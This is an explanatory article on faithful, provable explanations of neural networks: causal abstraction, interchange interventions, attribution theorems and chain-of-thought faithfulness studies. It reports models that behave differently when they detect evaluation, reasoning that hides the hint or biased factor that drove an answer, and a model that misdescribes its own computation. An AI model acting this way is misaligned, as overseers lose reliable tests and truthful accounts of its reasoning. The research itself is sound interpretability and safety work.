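# Provably Faithful Explanations of AI Models for Questions of Robustness, Fairness and Deployment Safety

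## Three questions about a model and the case for provably faithful explanations

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an account of why the model produces its outputs. It is faithful to the degree that it matches how the model actually produces them, and provably faithful when a mathematical proof establishes the match over a stated range of inputs. Researchers want such explanations because people in medicine, commerce and law now rely on models that nobody can understand by looking at them, and because an explanation can sound right but be wrong about the model. Much of this work belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between input and output.

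In an October 2022 post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and five co-authors described the central difficulty as something of a paradox. A deep learning model is a closed, deterministic system, and its builders know every causal relationship between its parts. Anyone with the code can trace the operations one by one from input to output, as teachers do in class. But tracing them doesn't settle whether the model is robust to specific kinds of input, treats all groups fairly, or is safe to deploy, which are the questions that make people ask for an explanation. Geiger and his co-authors concluded that to address these questions, researchers need methods that are "provably faithful to the low-level details" and yet "stated in higher-level conceptual terms".

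The puzzle arose in the study of the mind before it arose in AI. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask the reader to imagine brain scientists who can record and alter neural activity without limit. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have held that even these scientists would be far from explaining thought. Researchers who study artificial networks are largely in this position, since computing power is the only limit on what they can record and alter.

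### What a network computes, and two ways to describe it

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers, which may encode a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common function keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input. Large language models have billions of weights, but a network of three units is enough to show the problem.

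*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a network of this size that takes two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns the larger. The first unit computes *a* − *b*, the second *b* − *a* and the third *a* + *b*, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is half the sum of the three activations. The table shows the arithmetic for four pairs of inputs, the last two of which fall outside the positive numbers the network was meant for.

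| Inputs *a*, *b* | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output | Larger number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, −3 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| −3, −5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

Each row records everything the network computes for one pair of numbers, but it gives no information about any other pair. The sentence "the network returns the larger number" describes the output for every pair where it is true, and a little algebra shows which pairs those are. One of the first two units holds the gap between the numbers and the other holds zero. When *a* + *b* is zero or more, the output is half the sum plus half the gap, which is the larger number. When *a* + *b* is negative, the third unit drops to zero and the output is half the gap, which is never the larger number. Testing the network on a million positive pairs would not reveal this error.

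Both the arithmetic and the sentence can be written as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with functions that determine each variable from others. The network's own causal model has six variables: two inputs, three activations and the output. This is the low-level model because it describes the network by its weights, activations and arithmetic operations. A high-level explanation is simpler, and its variables stand for things that people have words for. One candidate for this network has a single variable between input and output, which represents whether the first number is at least as large as the second. If it is, the output copies the first number; otherwise, it copies the second.

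An intervention sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. If an experimenter inputs 3 and 5 but holds the third unit at 0, the output falls from 5 to 1. Interventions matter because an experimenter cannot tell from observation alone whether a part affects the output or only varies with it.

They also show that the compare-and-copy explanation is wrong about the network's inner steps. Under that explanation, switching the answer from "no" to "yes" while the inputs remain 3 and 5 changes the output from 5 to 3. The matching change in the network sets the first two units to 2 and 0, their activations when the inputs are 5 and 3. The output stays at 5, because the last step adds the two activations and swapping them doesn't change their sum. Geiger and colleagues arrive at compare-and-copy when they simplify this network, and it correctly describes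 the network's outputs on positive numbers. "Half the sum plus half the gap" gives the same outputs and also describes the steps correctly.

### Three questions about inputs nobody has tried

Suppose that a lender wants to use a much larger network to decide on loan applications. The three questions from the Stanford post then become:

- **Robustness:** For every application of a stated kind, such as those in a language that was rare in the training data, does the model give an acceptable decision?
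- **Fairness:** Across all the people who may apply, do the model's decisions depend on group membership in a way that a stated standard forbids?
- **Safety:** Over all the situations that the model will meet in use, does the risk of a stated harm stay below an agreed limit?

Each sentence has a blank that somebody has to fill in with the kind of input, the standard of fairness, or the harm and its limit. All three sentences also contain the word "every" or "all". A form with 30 yes-or-no fields allows more than a billion applications, and a text of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10<sup>80</sup>. No lender will try more than a small fraction of these. An audit of last year's decisions usefully shows how the model treated last year's applicants, but the lender is deciding about next year's.

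### The argument in four premises

Geiger, Potts and their co-authors made their case in a few sentences. The steps below were added in reconstructing it, and they might word parts of it differently.

1. The three questions reach beyond the inputs that anyone has tested.
2. The people who must decide need answers in human concepts.
3. A conclusion about a high-level explanation carries over to the model only if the two match in the respects, and over the range, that the question concerns.
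4. Plausibility, accuracy on tests and partial agreement do not establish that match.

Conclusion: an explanation that is to answer these questions needs a guarantee of faithfulness.

Premise 1 matters because models often behave differently in new conditions than they do in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contains two examples. Performance declines with unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Some models can also distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. More tests of the same sort do not help much with such a model, because its output depends partly on whether it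 is being tested.

This premise is open to doubt because a large and well-chosen sample of tested inputs can support conclusions about untested ones. Potts, who co-wrote the post, is partly sympathetic to this view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). If his livelihood depended on assessing the risk of a deployment, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs that try to make the model fail. He would also invest in interpretability, to support the tests and to prepare for when they stop working, which he regards as inevitable as the stakes rise and the scenarios become more adversarial.

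The need for human concepts (premise 2) follows from the wording of the questions, which use terms such as "group", "harm" and "acceptable decision" rather than names of activations. Potts (2023), in *Causal abstraction for faithful, human-interpretable model explanations*, argued that seriously addressing trust, safety and bias requires knowing whether and how models represent and use concepts that people can interpret. European law makes a related demand. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the case of a customer who was refused a contract by an Austrian mobile telephone operator because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The Court held that the explanation she receives must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. According to Mondaq's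 *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, under paragraph 59 of the judgment neither handing over a complex mathematical formula nor describing every step of the process in detail meets this duty. Complete knowledge of a network supplies more or less these two things. Whether everyone who decides needs concepts in this sense remains open, since a regulator might be content with a direct proof about a model's outputs and no account of its reasoning.

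An explanation can be easy to understand and still misdescribe the model. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) therefore requires an explanation to be both understandable to humans and consistent with the low-level causal details. Premise 3 adds that the consistency has to be of the right kind and extent, and the three-unit network illustrates both points. Extent matters because "It returns the larger number" supports conclusions about positive inputs but fails for −3 and −5. Kind matters because compare-and-copy gives the correct output for every positive pair but misdescribes the steps. That error is harmless if the question is only which number the network returns, but decisive if the question is whether the network uses the fact that one particular input is larger. Questions about fairness are often of this second type, since people want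 to know whether a model uses an applicant's ethnicity as well as which applicants it accepts. A critic could accept all this and still ask what "match" means, because a sufficiently loose rule for pairing parts of a network with high-level variables lets almost any explanation pass.

Plausibility, the first item in premise 4, is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), whom the Stanford post cites for the notion of faithfulness, warn against confusing the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness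 either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and their results would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

Agreement with data is also a weak safeguard. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent with BERT, a language model, using random weights in place of trained ones. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these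 activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple classifier could predict the verdict from them with some success. Because the network had learned nothing, any explanation of how it learned to represent sentiment would be false.

Comparing the network with a randomised copy catches some errors of this type, but Méloux and colleagues call that a very low bar. They see a deeper problem in that several explanations can often fit the observations equally well yet differ by any amount on unseen inputs, which are the inputs the three questions concern. One may doubt premise 4's claim that partial agreement is always too little, since a small, known error rate might be good enough where little is at stake.

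Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that years of work on the inner mechanisms of models have failed to provide insight into their behaviour. A narrower difficulty is whether any explanation can be provably faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful interpretation, which they call a "unicorn", because an explanation loses information by simplifying and will deviate from the model for some inputs. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular tasks or regions of the input space. Geiger and colleagues agree that faithfulness should come in degrees, but add that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some domains of input. The two demands are compatible if a guarantee states which inputs it covers. For example,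 "It returns the larger number" is false of the three-unit network over all inputs, but provably true for every pair whose sum is not negative.

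## What makes an explanation faithful

For Jacovi and Goldberg, faithfulness concerns "the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", but they find no standard account of what a network's reasoning process is or how anyone could compare two of them. Researchers have instead devised tests for properties that they expect good explanations to have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

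- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more to the reasoning than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Researchers mostly use the assumptions to show that an explanation is unfaithful, which takes only one counterexample. Confirming that an explanation is faithful is much harder. For example, to confirm that it treats similar inputs alike, they would have to check a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

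### Accurate, convincing and complete explanations

Behavioural fidelity is not a sufficient test of faithfulness, because models can compute the same outputs in different ways. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a network that adds three numbers without error. Two such networks could each have two internal units whose activations add up to the output. In the "left adder", one unit holds the sum of the first two numbers and the other holds the third. In the "right adder", one unit holds the first number and the other holds the sum of the last two.

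The explanation "it adds the first two numbers, then adds the third" gives the correct output for both networks on every input, but it is faithful only to the left adder. The right adder's units hold 1 and 8 for the inputs 1, 3 and 5, and also for the inputs 1, 2 and 6. The first two numbers add up to 4 in one case and 3 in the other, so no rule can recover their sum from these units. Intervening on the left adder to change its subtotal from 4 to 9 raises its output from 9 to 14, as the explanation predicts, but the right adder has no such subtotal to change. Interchange interventions make this kind of check systematic. Fidelity is still useful for rejecting explanations, because an explanation that gives the wrong output for some input is wrong about the model on that input.

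A convincing explanation can be false even when its final answer matches the model's. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 by way of a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers traced the computation inside the model, they found that it had started from the hinted 4 and worked backwards to the 0.8 that would lead to it. A reader who checked only whether the derivation looked like mathematics might well have accepted it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

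A further property is completeness, which means that an explanation includes every factor that was critical to the output. Barez and colleagues give another of Lindsey's cases, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, worked out 36 + 59. Inside the model, ordinary addition ran alongside something like a lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, but left out the lookup. Barez and colleagues call this kind of account "lossy, not false". Every explanation simplifies, so the practical issue is whether the missing part matters to the person asking.

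The Stanford post cites Jacovi and Goldberg when it calls for "provably faithful" methods, but they ask for degrees of faithfulness, which do not require proof. The Stanford group adds the requirement of proof on the basis of premise 4, which claims that weaker evidence does not establish that an explanation matches the model.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution puts premise 4 to the test, because people use it widely and its best-known methods come with proofs. It gives each feature of an input a score for its contribution to the model's output. An applicant for a loan might learn that income added 30 points and existing debt took away 12. Three common methods arrive at such scores differently:

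- LIME generates random inputs near the applicant's, records the model's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum of the features to them. The weights are the scores.
- SHAP starts from a baseline, such as the applicants in the training data, and switches the features one at a time to this applicant's values. A feature's score is the average change in output when it switches, taken over every possible order of switching.
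- Integrated Gradients moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant's values. It averages the slope of the output with respect to a feature along the way and multiplies this by the distance that the feature travels.

SHAP has two properties that make its scores look trustworthy, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on the model. One is also called completeness, but here it means only that the scores add up. Their total equals the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline:

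score<sub>1</sub> + … + score<sub>*p*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

The other property is linearity. If the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with both properties can fail to show how the model would respond if a feature changed, which is what people often use them for. For example, suppose three lending models each add points for income to points for debt. The applicant earns 50,000, and the baseline is one person who earns 20,000. The table gives each model's income points, which change in a straight line between the rows.

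| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 50,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60,000 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| **Score for income** | **+30** | **+30** | **−40** |

By linearity, the score for income depends only on the income points. By completeness, it must equal the applicant's income points minus the baseline's. Integrated Gradients gives the same result for model B by adding up the changes in points between the baseline and the applicant. The points rise by 2 per thousand over the first 20,000 and fall by 1 per thousand over the last 10,000, so the score is 40 − 10 = 30.

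Suppose the applicant asks whether earning 10,000 more would help. The raise would add 10 points under model A and subtract 10 under model B, yet income's score is +30 in both. Under model C the raise would also add 10 points, but income's score is −40. If a model gave 50 points at the baseline, income's score would be zero however much income mattered near 50,000. People do read scores in these ways. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

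The main theorem generalises the example. Take any two ways in which a model might respond as one feature varies within a chosen range around its present value, such as rising and falling. A user sees the scores and has to decide which response the model has. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the user's lowest probability of being right across all models with one response, and *s*<sub>1</sub> the lowest across all models with the other. Then for every complete and linear method

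*s*<sub>0</sub> + *s*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously and some of the baseline to lie outside the chosen range. It also requires the class of possible models to include, for each of the two responses, a function that has that response inside the range and follows straight lines outside it. Large networks made of units that replace negative sums with zero meet this second condition, because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

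The proof builds models like those in the table. Each has a fixed response inside the range and a straight piece outside it, where part of the baseline lies. Tilting the straight piece changes the model's average output over the baseline, and therefore the feature's score, without changing the response inside the range. The right tilt can give the score any value, so a rising model and a falling model can have the same score. A user who answers "rising" with probability *q* on seeing that score is right about the rising model with probability *q* and about the falling one with probability 1 − *q*, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

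This is a worst case over a very large class of models, and training might produce better-behaved ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even for a simple family of one-variable formulas with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's response more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they shifted features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and checked whether the scores could be used to predict which direction would raise the output and which features the output was unusually sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, which lacks the two properties, and methods based on the slope of the output at or near the input did much better on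 some of the tables. On images, every method was near guessing.

Attribution does help under narrower assumptions. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the slope at the input reliably predicts the effect. In the table, the slopes at 50,000 are +1, −1 and +1 per thousand, which correctly separate model B from the other two.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, any sizeable effect covers some minimum range of inputs, so random trials will eventually reveal it. For ten features, such as ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect with more than 90% probability and no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

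These results support premise 4 and make it more precise. SHAP's scores provably add up, but the proof doesn't cover how the model responds, so "provably" means little without a statement of what the proof establishes. But running the model many times answers the applicant's question without any explanation, so the argument for faithful explanations is weaker when the question concerns only a few features and only the model's outputs.

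### Explanations that language models give of themselves

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Many write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering, and people often read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% relied on it as an account of the model's workings, for example to diagnose errors or support a safety claim.

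A common test is to add a hint to a question and check whether it appears in the model's reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Five hints were sentences or tags added to the question, and the sixth changed the order of the options. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. One of the five textual hints was influential in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint.

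In 69.7% of these cases, the reasoning mentioned what had apparently changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) rescored the same 10,276 cases by searching for key phrases and, where the search found nothing, using a panel of three language models.

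| Hint | Cases | Reasoning uses the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning uses the hint, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
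| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The largest gap concerns the professor's opinion. A phrase search counts any mention of it, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. The choice of judge also changes which model ranks first. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first by phrase search and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4. Rates from studies that used different judges therefore cannot be compared.

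Which text people read also matters. Reasoning models produce a long stretch of "thinking" and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The search found the hint in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the final answer would see no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

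Hint tests also have weaknesses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models do not always give the same output twice, so a single run is not decisive evidence. Young ran each prompt once, so some answers may have switched by chance, in which case the reasoning was right to omit the hint. The tests also examine only answers that a hint changed, so a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it affected the answer, would get a perfect score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision.

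Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small language models, finding that at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test in every setting. When they replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint. They also had the models answer each question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor hint was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

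Their objection is sound for some omissions, but a user who reads one explanation gains nothing from the fifteen others. The disagreement is partly over the definition of faithfulness, which includes completeness for Barez and colleagues but not for Zaman and Srivastava. For questions of robustness, fairness and safety, the importance of an omission depends on which factor is missing. If a lender asks whether an applicant's religion affects decisions, an explanation that omits religion fails even when every step in it is true. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found a model whose loan decisions shifted with religion, although its reasoning seldom cited religion.

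Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "no" to both. It compared hemispheres for one question, and for the other it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. The researchers collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the answers conflicted strongly and in line with a general lean towards "yes" or "no". Rates for 15 leading models of the time ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The low rates are encouraging, but the test can detect only explanations that clash with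 each other. A model could answer every pair consistently and still reach its answers in a way its reasoning does not describe.

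## Causal abstraction: when a simple model stands in for a network

Researchers can test an explanation by making matching interventions on it and on the network. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if these interventions always have the same effect on both. It can then stand in for the network, because anyone can use it to work out on paper how the network would respond to such interventions, without reading the weights.

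### Swapping one number in an adding network

For example, suppose the adding network in the Stanford AI Lab post has three internal units, A, B and C. The hypothesis is that A holds *S*<sub>1</sub> (the sum of the first two numbers), C holds *w* (a copy of the third), and the network outputs *S*<sub>1</sub> + *w*.

An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is 1, 3, 5, for which *S*<sub>1</sub> is 4 and the output is 9, and the source is 4, 5, 6, for which *S*<sub>1</sub> is 9. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activation of unit A, then runs it on the base with the recorded activation in place of A's own. In the explanation, the same swap changes *S*<sub>1</sub> to 9 and leaves *w* at 5, so the output should be 14. The table shows what would happen if unit A held something else.

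| What unit A holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers, as the hypothesis says | 14 |
| The sum of all three numbers, which the output copies | 15 |
| The first number, while another unit holds the sum of the last two | 12 |
| The third number, while another unit holds the sum of the first two | 10 |
| Anything at all, if the output ignores unit A | 9 |

An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, but one success is weak evidence. If the source had been 4, 5, 5, a unit that held the sum of all three numbers would also have given 14. An output of 12 refutes the claim that unit A holds *S*<sub>1</sub>, though some other unit might still hold it. If swapping unit A leaves the output at 9 for this pair and doesn't change the output for any other pair, the unit is inert.

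A unit can hold exactly the right number and have no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes an adding network in which one unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, *S*<sub>1</sub>, another holds the third number, *w*, and another holds the total. The output copies the total and does not depend on the other two units. Researchers often look for information in a network with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from the activations. A probe would still find both *S*<sub>1</sub> and *w* in this network without error.

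If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, a computer can check every case. There are 1,000 inputs, so there are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million ordered pairs of base and source for *S*<sub>1</sub>, and another million for *w*. An inert unit gives the predicted output for 67,000 of the *S*<sub>1</sub> pairs, because *S*<sub>1</sub> is the same for both inputs and the swap should change nothing. A unit that holds only the first number, as in the right adder, gives the predicted output for the 100,000 pairs whose second digits are equal. Swapping *S*<sub>1</sub> and *w* together takes a base and two sources, which makes a billion combinations. For the loan application with 30 yes-or-no fields, there are more than 10<sup>18</sup> pairs alone.

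Algebra can sometimes replace the count. In the left adder, unit A computes *x* + *y*, unit C computes *z*, and the network outputs their sum. If we replace unit A's value with the one it takes on a source input *x*′, *y*′, *z*′, the output becomes *x*′ + *y*′ + *z*, as the explanation predicts for any numbers. Geiger and colleagues similarly proved their explanation of an adding network, but they had chosen the network's weights to make the proof work. Training rarely produces weights that allow such a short proof.

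### Two maps and one equation

The general definition has to say what counts as a matching change. Geiger and colleagues do this with two functions between the network *L* and the explanation *H*, both written as causal models. The state map *τ* takes a complete state of the network, meaning the value of every input, activation and output, and returns a complete state of the explanation. The intervention map *ω* takes an intervention on the network and returns an intervention on the explanation. Let *L*<sub>*i*</sub> be the network under intervention *i*, and let Solve(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>) be the state it ends in. The two models match when, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

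*τ*(Solve(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Solve(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>).

Mathematicians draw this condition as a square with two routes from the bottom left corner to the top right:

| | Intervention | | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | *ω*(*i*) | → run *H* → | Solve(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>) |
| | ↑ *ω* | | ↑ *τ* |
| **Network** | *i* | → run *L* → | Solve(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>) |

One route runs the network and then translates the result, while the other translates the intervention and then runs the explanation. The diagram "commutes" if both routes always end in the same state. In the left adder, let *i* set the inputs to 1, 3 and 5, and unit A to 9. Both routes then end in a state with *S*<sub>1</sub> = 9, *w* = 5 and an output of 14.

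The intervention map *ω* can leave out some interventions on the network. It omits a change in unit B, for instance, because nothing in the explanation corresponds to it. But *τ* must map at least one network state to each state of the explanation, and *ω* must map at least one network intervention to each intervention on the explanation that the researchers want to reason about. If one intervention on the network fixes everything that another fixes and more, the same must be true of their translations.

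The definition so far allows *τ* to mix all the network's variables together. Constructive abstraction prevents this by dividing the network's variables into cells that do not overlap, one for each variable of the explanation, plus a leftover cell for variables that the explanation leaves out. For each variable *X* of the explanation, a function *π*<sub>*X*</sub> converts the values in its cell into a value of *X*. Applying these functions cell by cell gives both *τ* and *ω*, with *ω* defined only for interventions that fix whole cells. The cells and their functions make up the alignment map, and *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if the equation holds for the *τ* and *ω* that they produce.

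For the left adder, the cell of *S*<sub>1</sub> contains unit A, the cell of *w* contains unit C, unit B is left over, and the functions leave the numbers unchanged. For the three-unit network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, the correct explanation was "half the sum plus half the gap". The cell for the gap contains the first two units, *π* adds their activations, and the third unit is left over. With inputs 3 and 5, setting the first two units to 4 and 2 makes the gap 6. The explanation then predicts half of 8 plus half of 6, or 7, and the network returns (4 + 2 + 8)/2 = 7.

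Three operations turn this network into its explanation: dropping the third unit, merging the first two units into a single variable, and treating all pairs of activations with the same total as a single value. Geiger and colleagues proved that every alignment map of this kind breaks down into these operations. The explanation can drop a unit that the network uses. Here, the third unit supplies half the sum, but the explanation gets the same number directly from the inputs.

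The definition is harder to satisfy when an experimenter may put more values into a cell. With digits as inputs, unit A holds only whole numbers from 0 to 18, and an interchange intervention cannot set it to anything else. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) therefore distinguishes constructive abstraction from a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, which covers only the internal values that inputs produce. Geiger and colleagues avoid the distinction by leaving *π* undefined for all other values, so that interchange interventions are the only ones to check. The weaker relation may be enough for predicting ordinary runs, but it gives no assurance if an engineer later sets the unit to 40.

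Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger relation, in which each step of the explanation must match a corresponding part of the network. They leave open how often typical examples satisfy it.

The "hierarchical equality" task is small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Geiger and colleagues designed a network by hand to compare each pair and then compare the results. They listed 81 plain runs, 81<sup>2</sup> = 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 81<sup>3</sup> = 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. They confirmed in code that the equation holds in every case, so this explanation matches this network on every possible input.

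### Measuring partial agreement

Networks trained on complex tasks seldom satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers also need to measure how nearly they do. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction requires a measure of the distance between two states of the explanation, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the distances, such as their average or maximum. One of their examples compares ordinary addition with a model that adds only multiples of ten. Rounding both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding, instead of rounding the sum, gives a result 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens in 45% of cases. The average error is therefore 4.5 and the maximum is 10. Which figure matters depends on whether the user can tolerate an occasional large error.

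Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the most common version. It counts only whether the outputs agree, and it takes the average. For a set of inputs *X*,

IIA = (1/|*X*|<sup>2</sup>) Σ<sub>*b*,*s* ∈ *X*</sub> **1**[*L*(*b*, *s*) = *H*(*b*, *s*)],

where *L*(*b*, *s*) is the network's output on base *b* after a swap from source *s*, *H*(*b*, *s*) is the output that the explanation predicts, and **1**[…] equals 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to behavioural fidelity. The right adder shows how far apart the two measures can be. Its behavioural fidelity is perfect, but with *S*<sub>1</sub> mapped to the unit that holds the first number, its IIA is 10%.

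A network may also come close to the explanation and still fall short. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example that computes "and", which is true only if both inputs are true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, its two units compute

unit 1 = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
unit 2 = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

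and the network returns "true" if their sum is greater than 1. It gives the right answer for all four inputs. The explanation is that unit 1 represents the first input and unit 2 the second. An interchange intervention combines unit 1 from one run with unit 2 from another. The table lists the combinations for which the explanation predicts "true".

| Inputs in the run that supplies unit 1 | Inputs in the run that supplies unit 2 | Sum | Network's output |
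|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | False |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | False |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 | True |

Each combination occurs twice, once when unit 1 is swapped and once when unit 2 is, so six of the 32 possible interventions fail and the IIA is 81.25%. The network reaches its threshold only because each unit also includes a small contribution from the other input.

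The failed swaps put the network into states that no input produces. These failures do not matter for a network with only four possible inputs, because somebody can test all four. But a solution that does not follow the explanation may fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the Stanford AI Lab post points out.

### The 2021 study of language inference

The first full-scale trial of the method on a language model used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Geiger and colleagues gave the model artificial sentences full of quantifiers and negations, such as the contradictory pair "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm produced the correct answers by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences. This algorithm also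 served as the high-level explanation.

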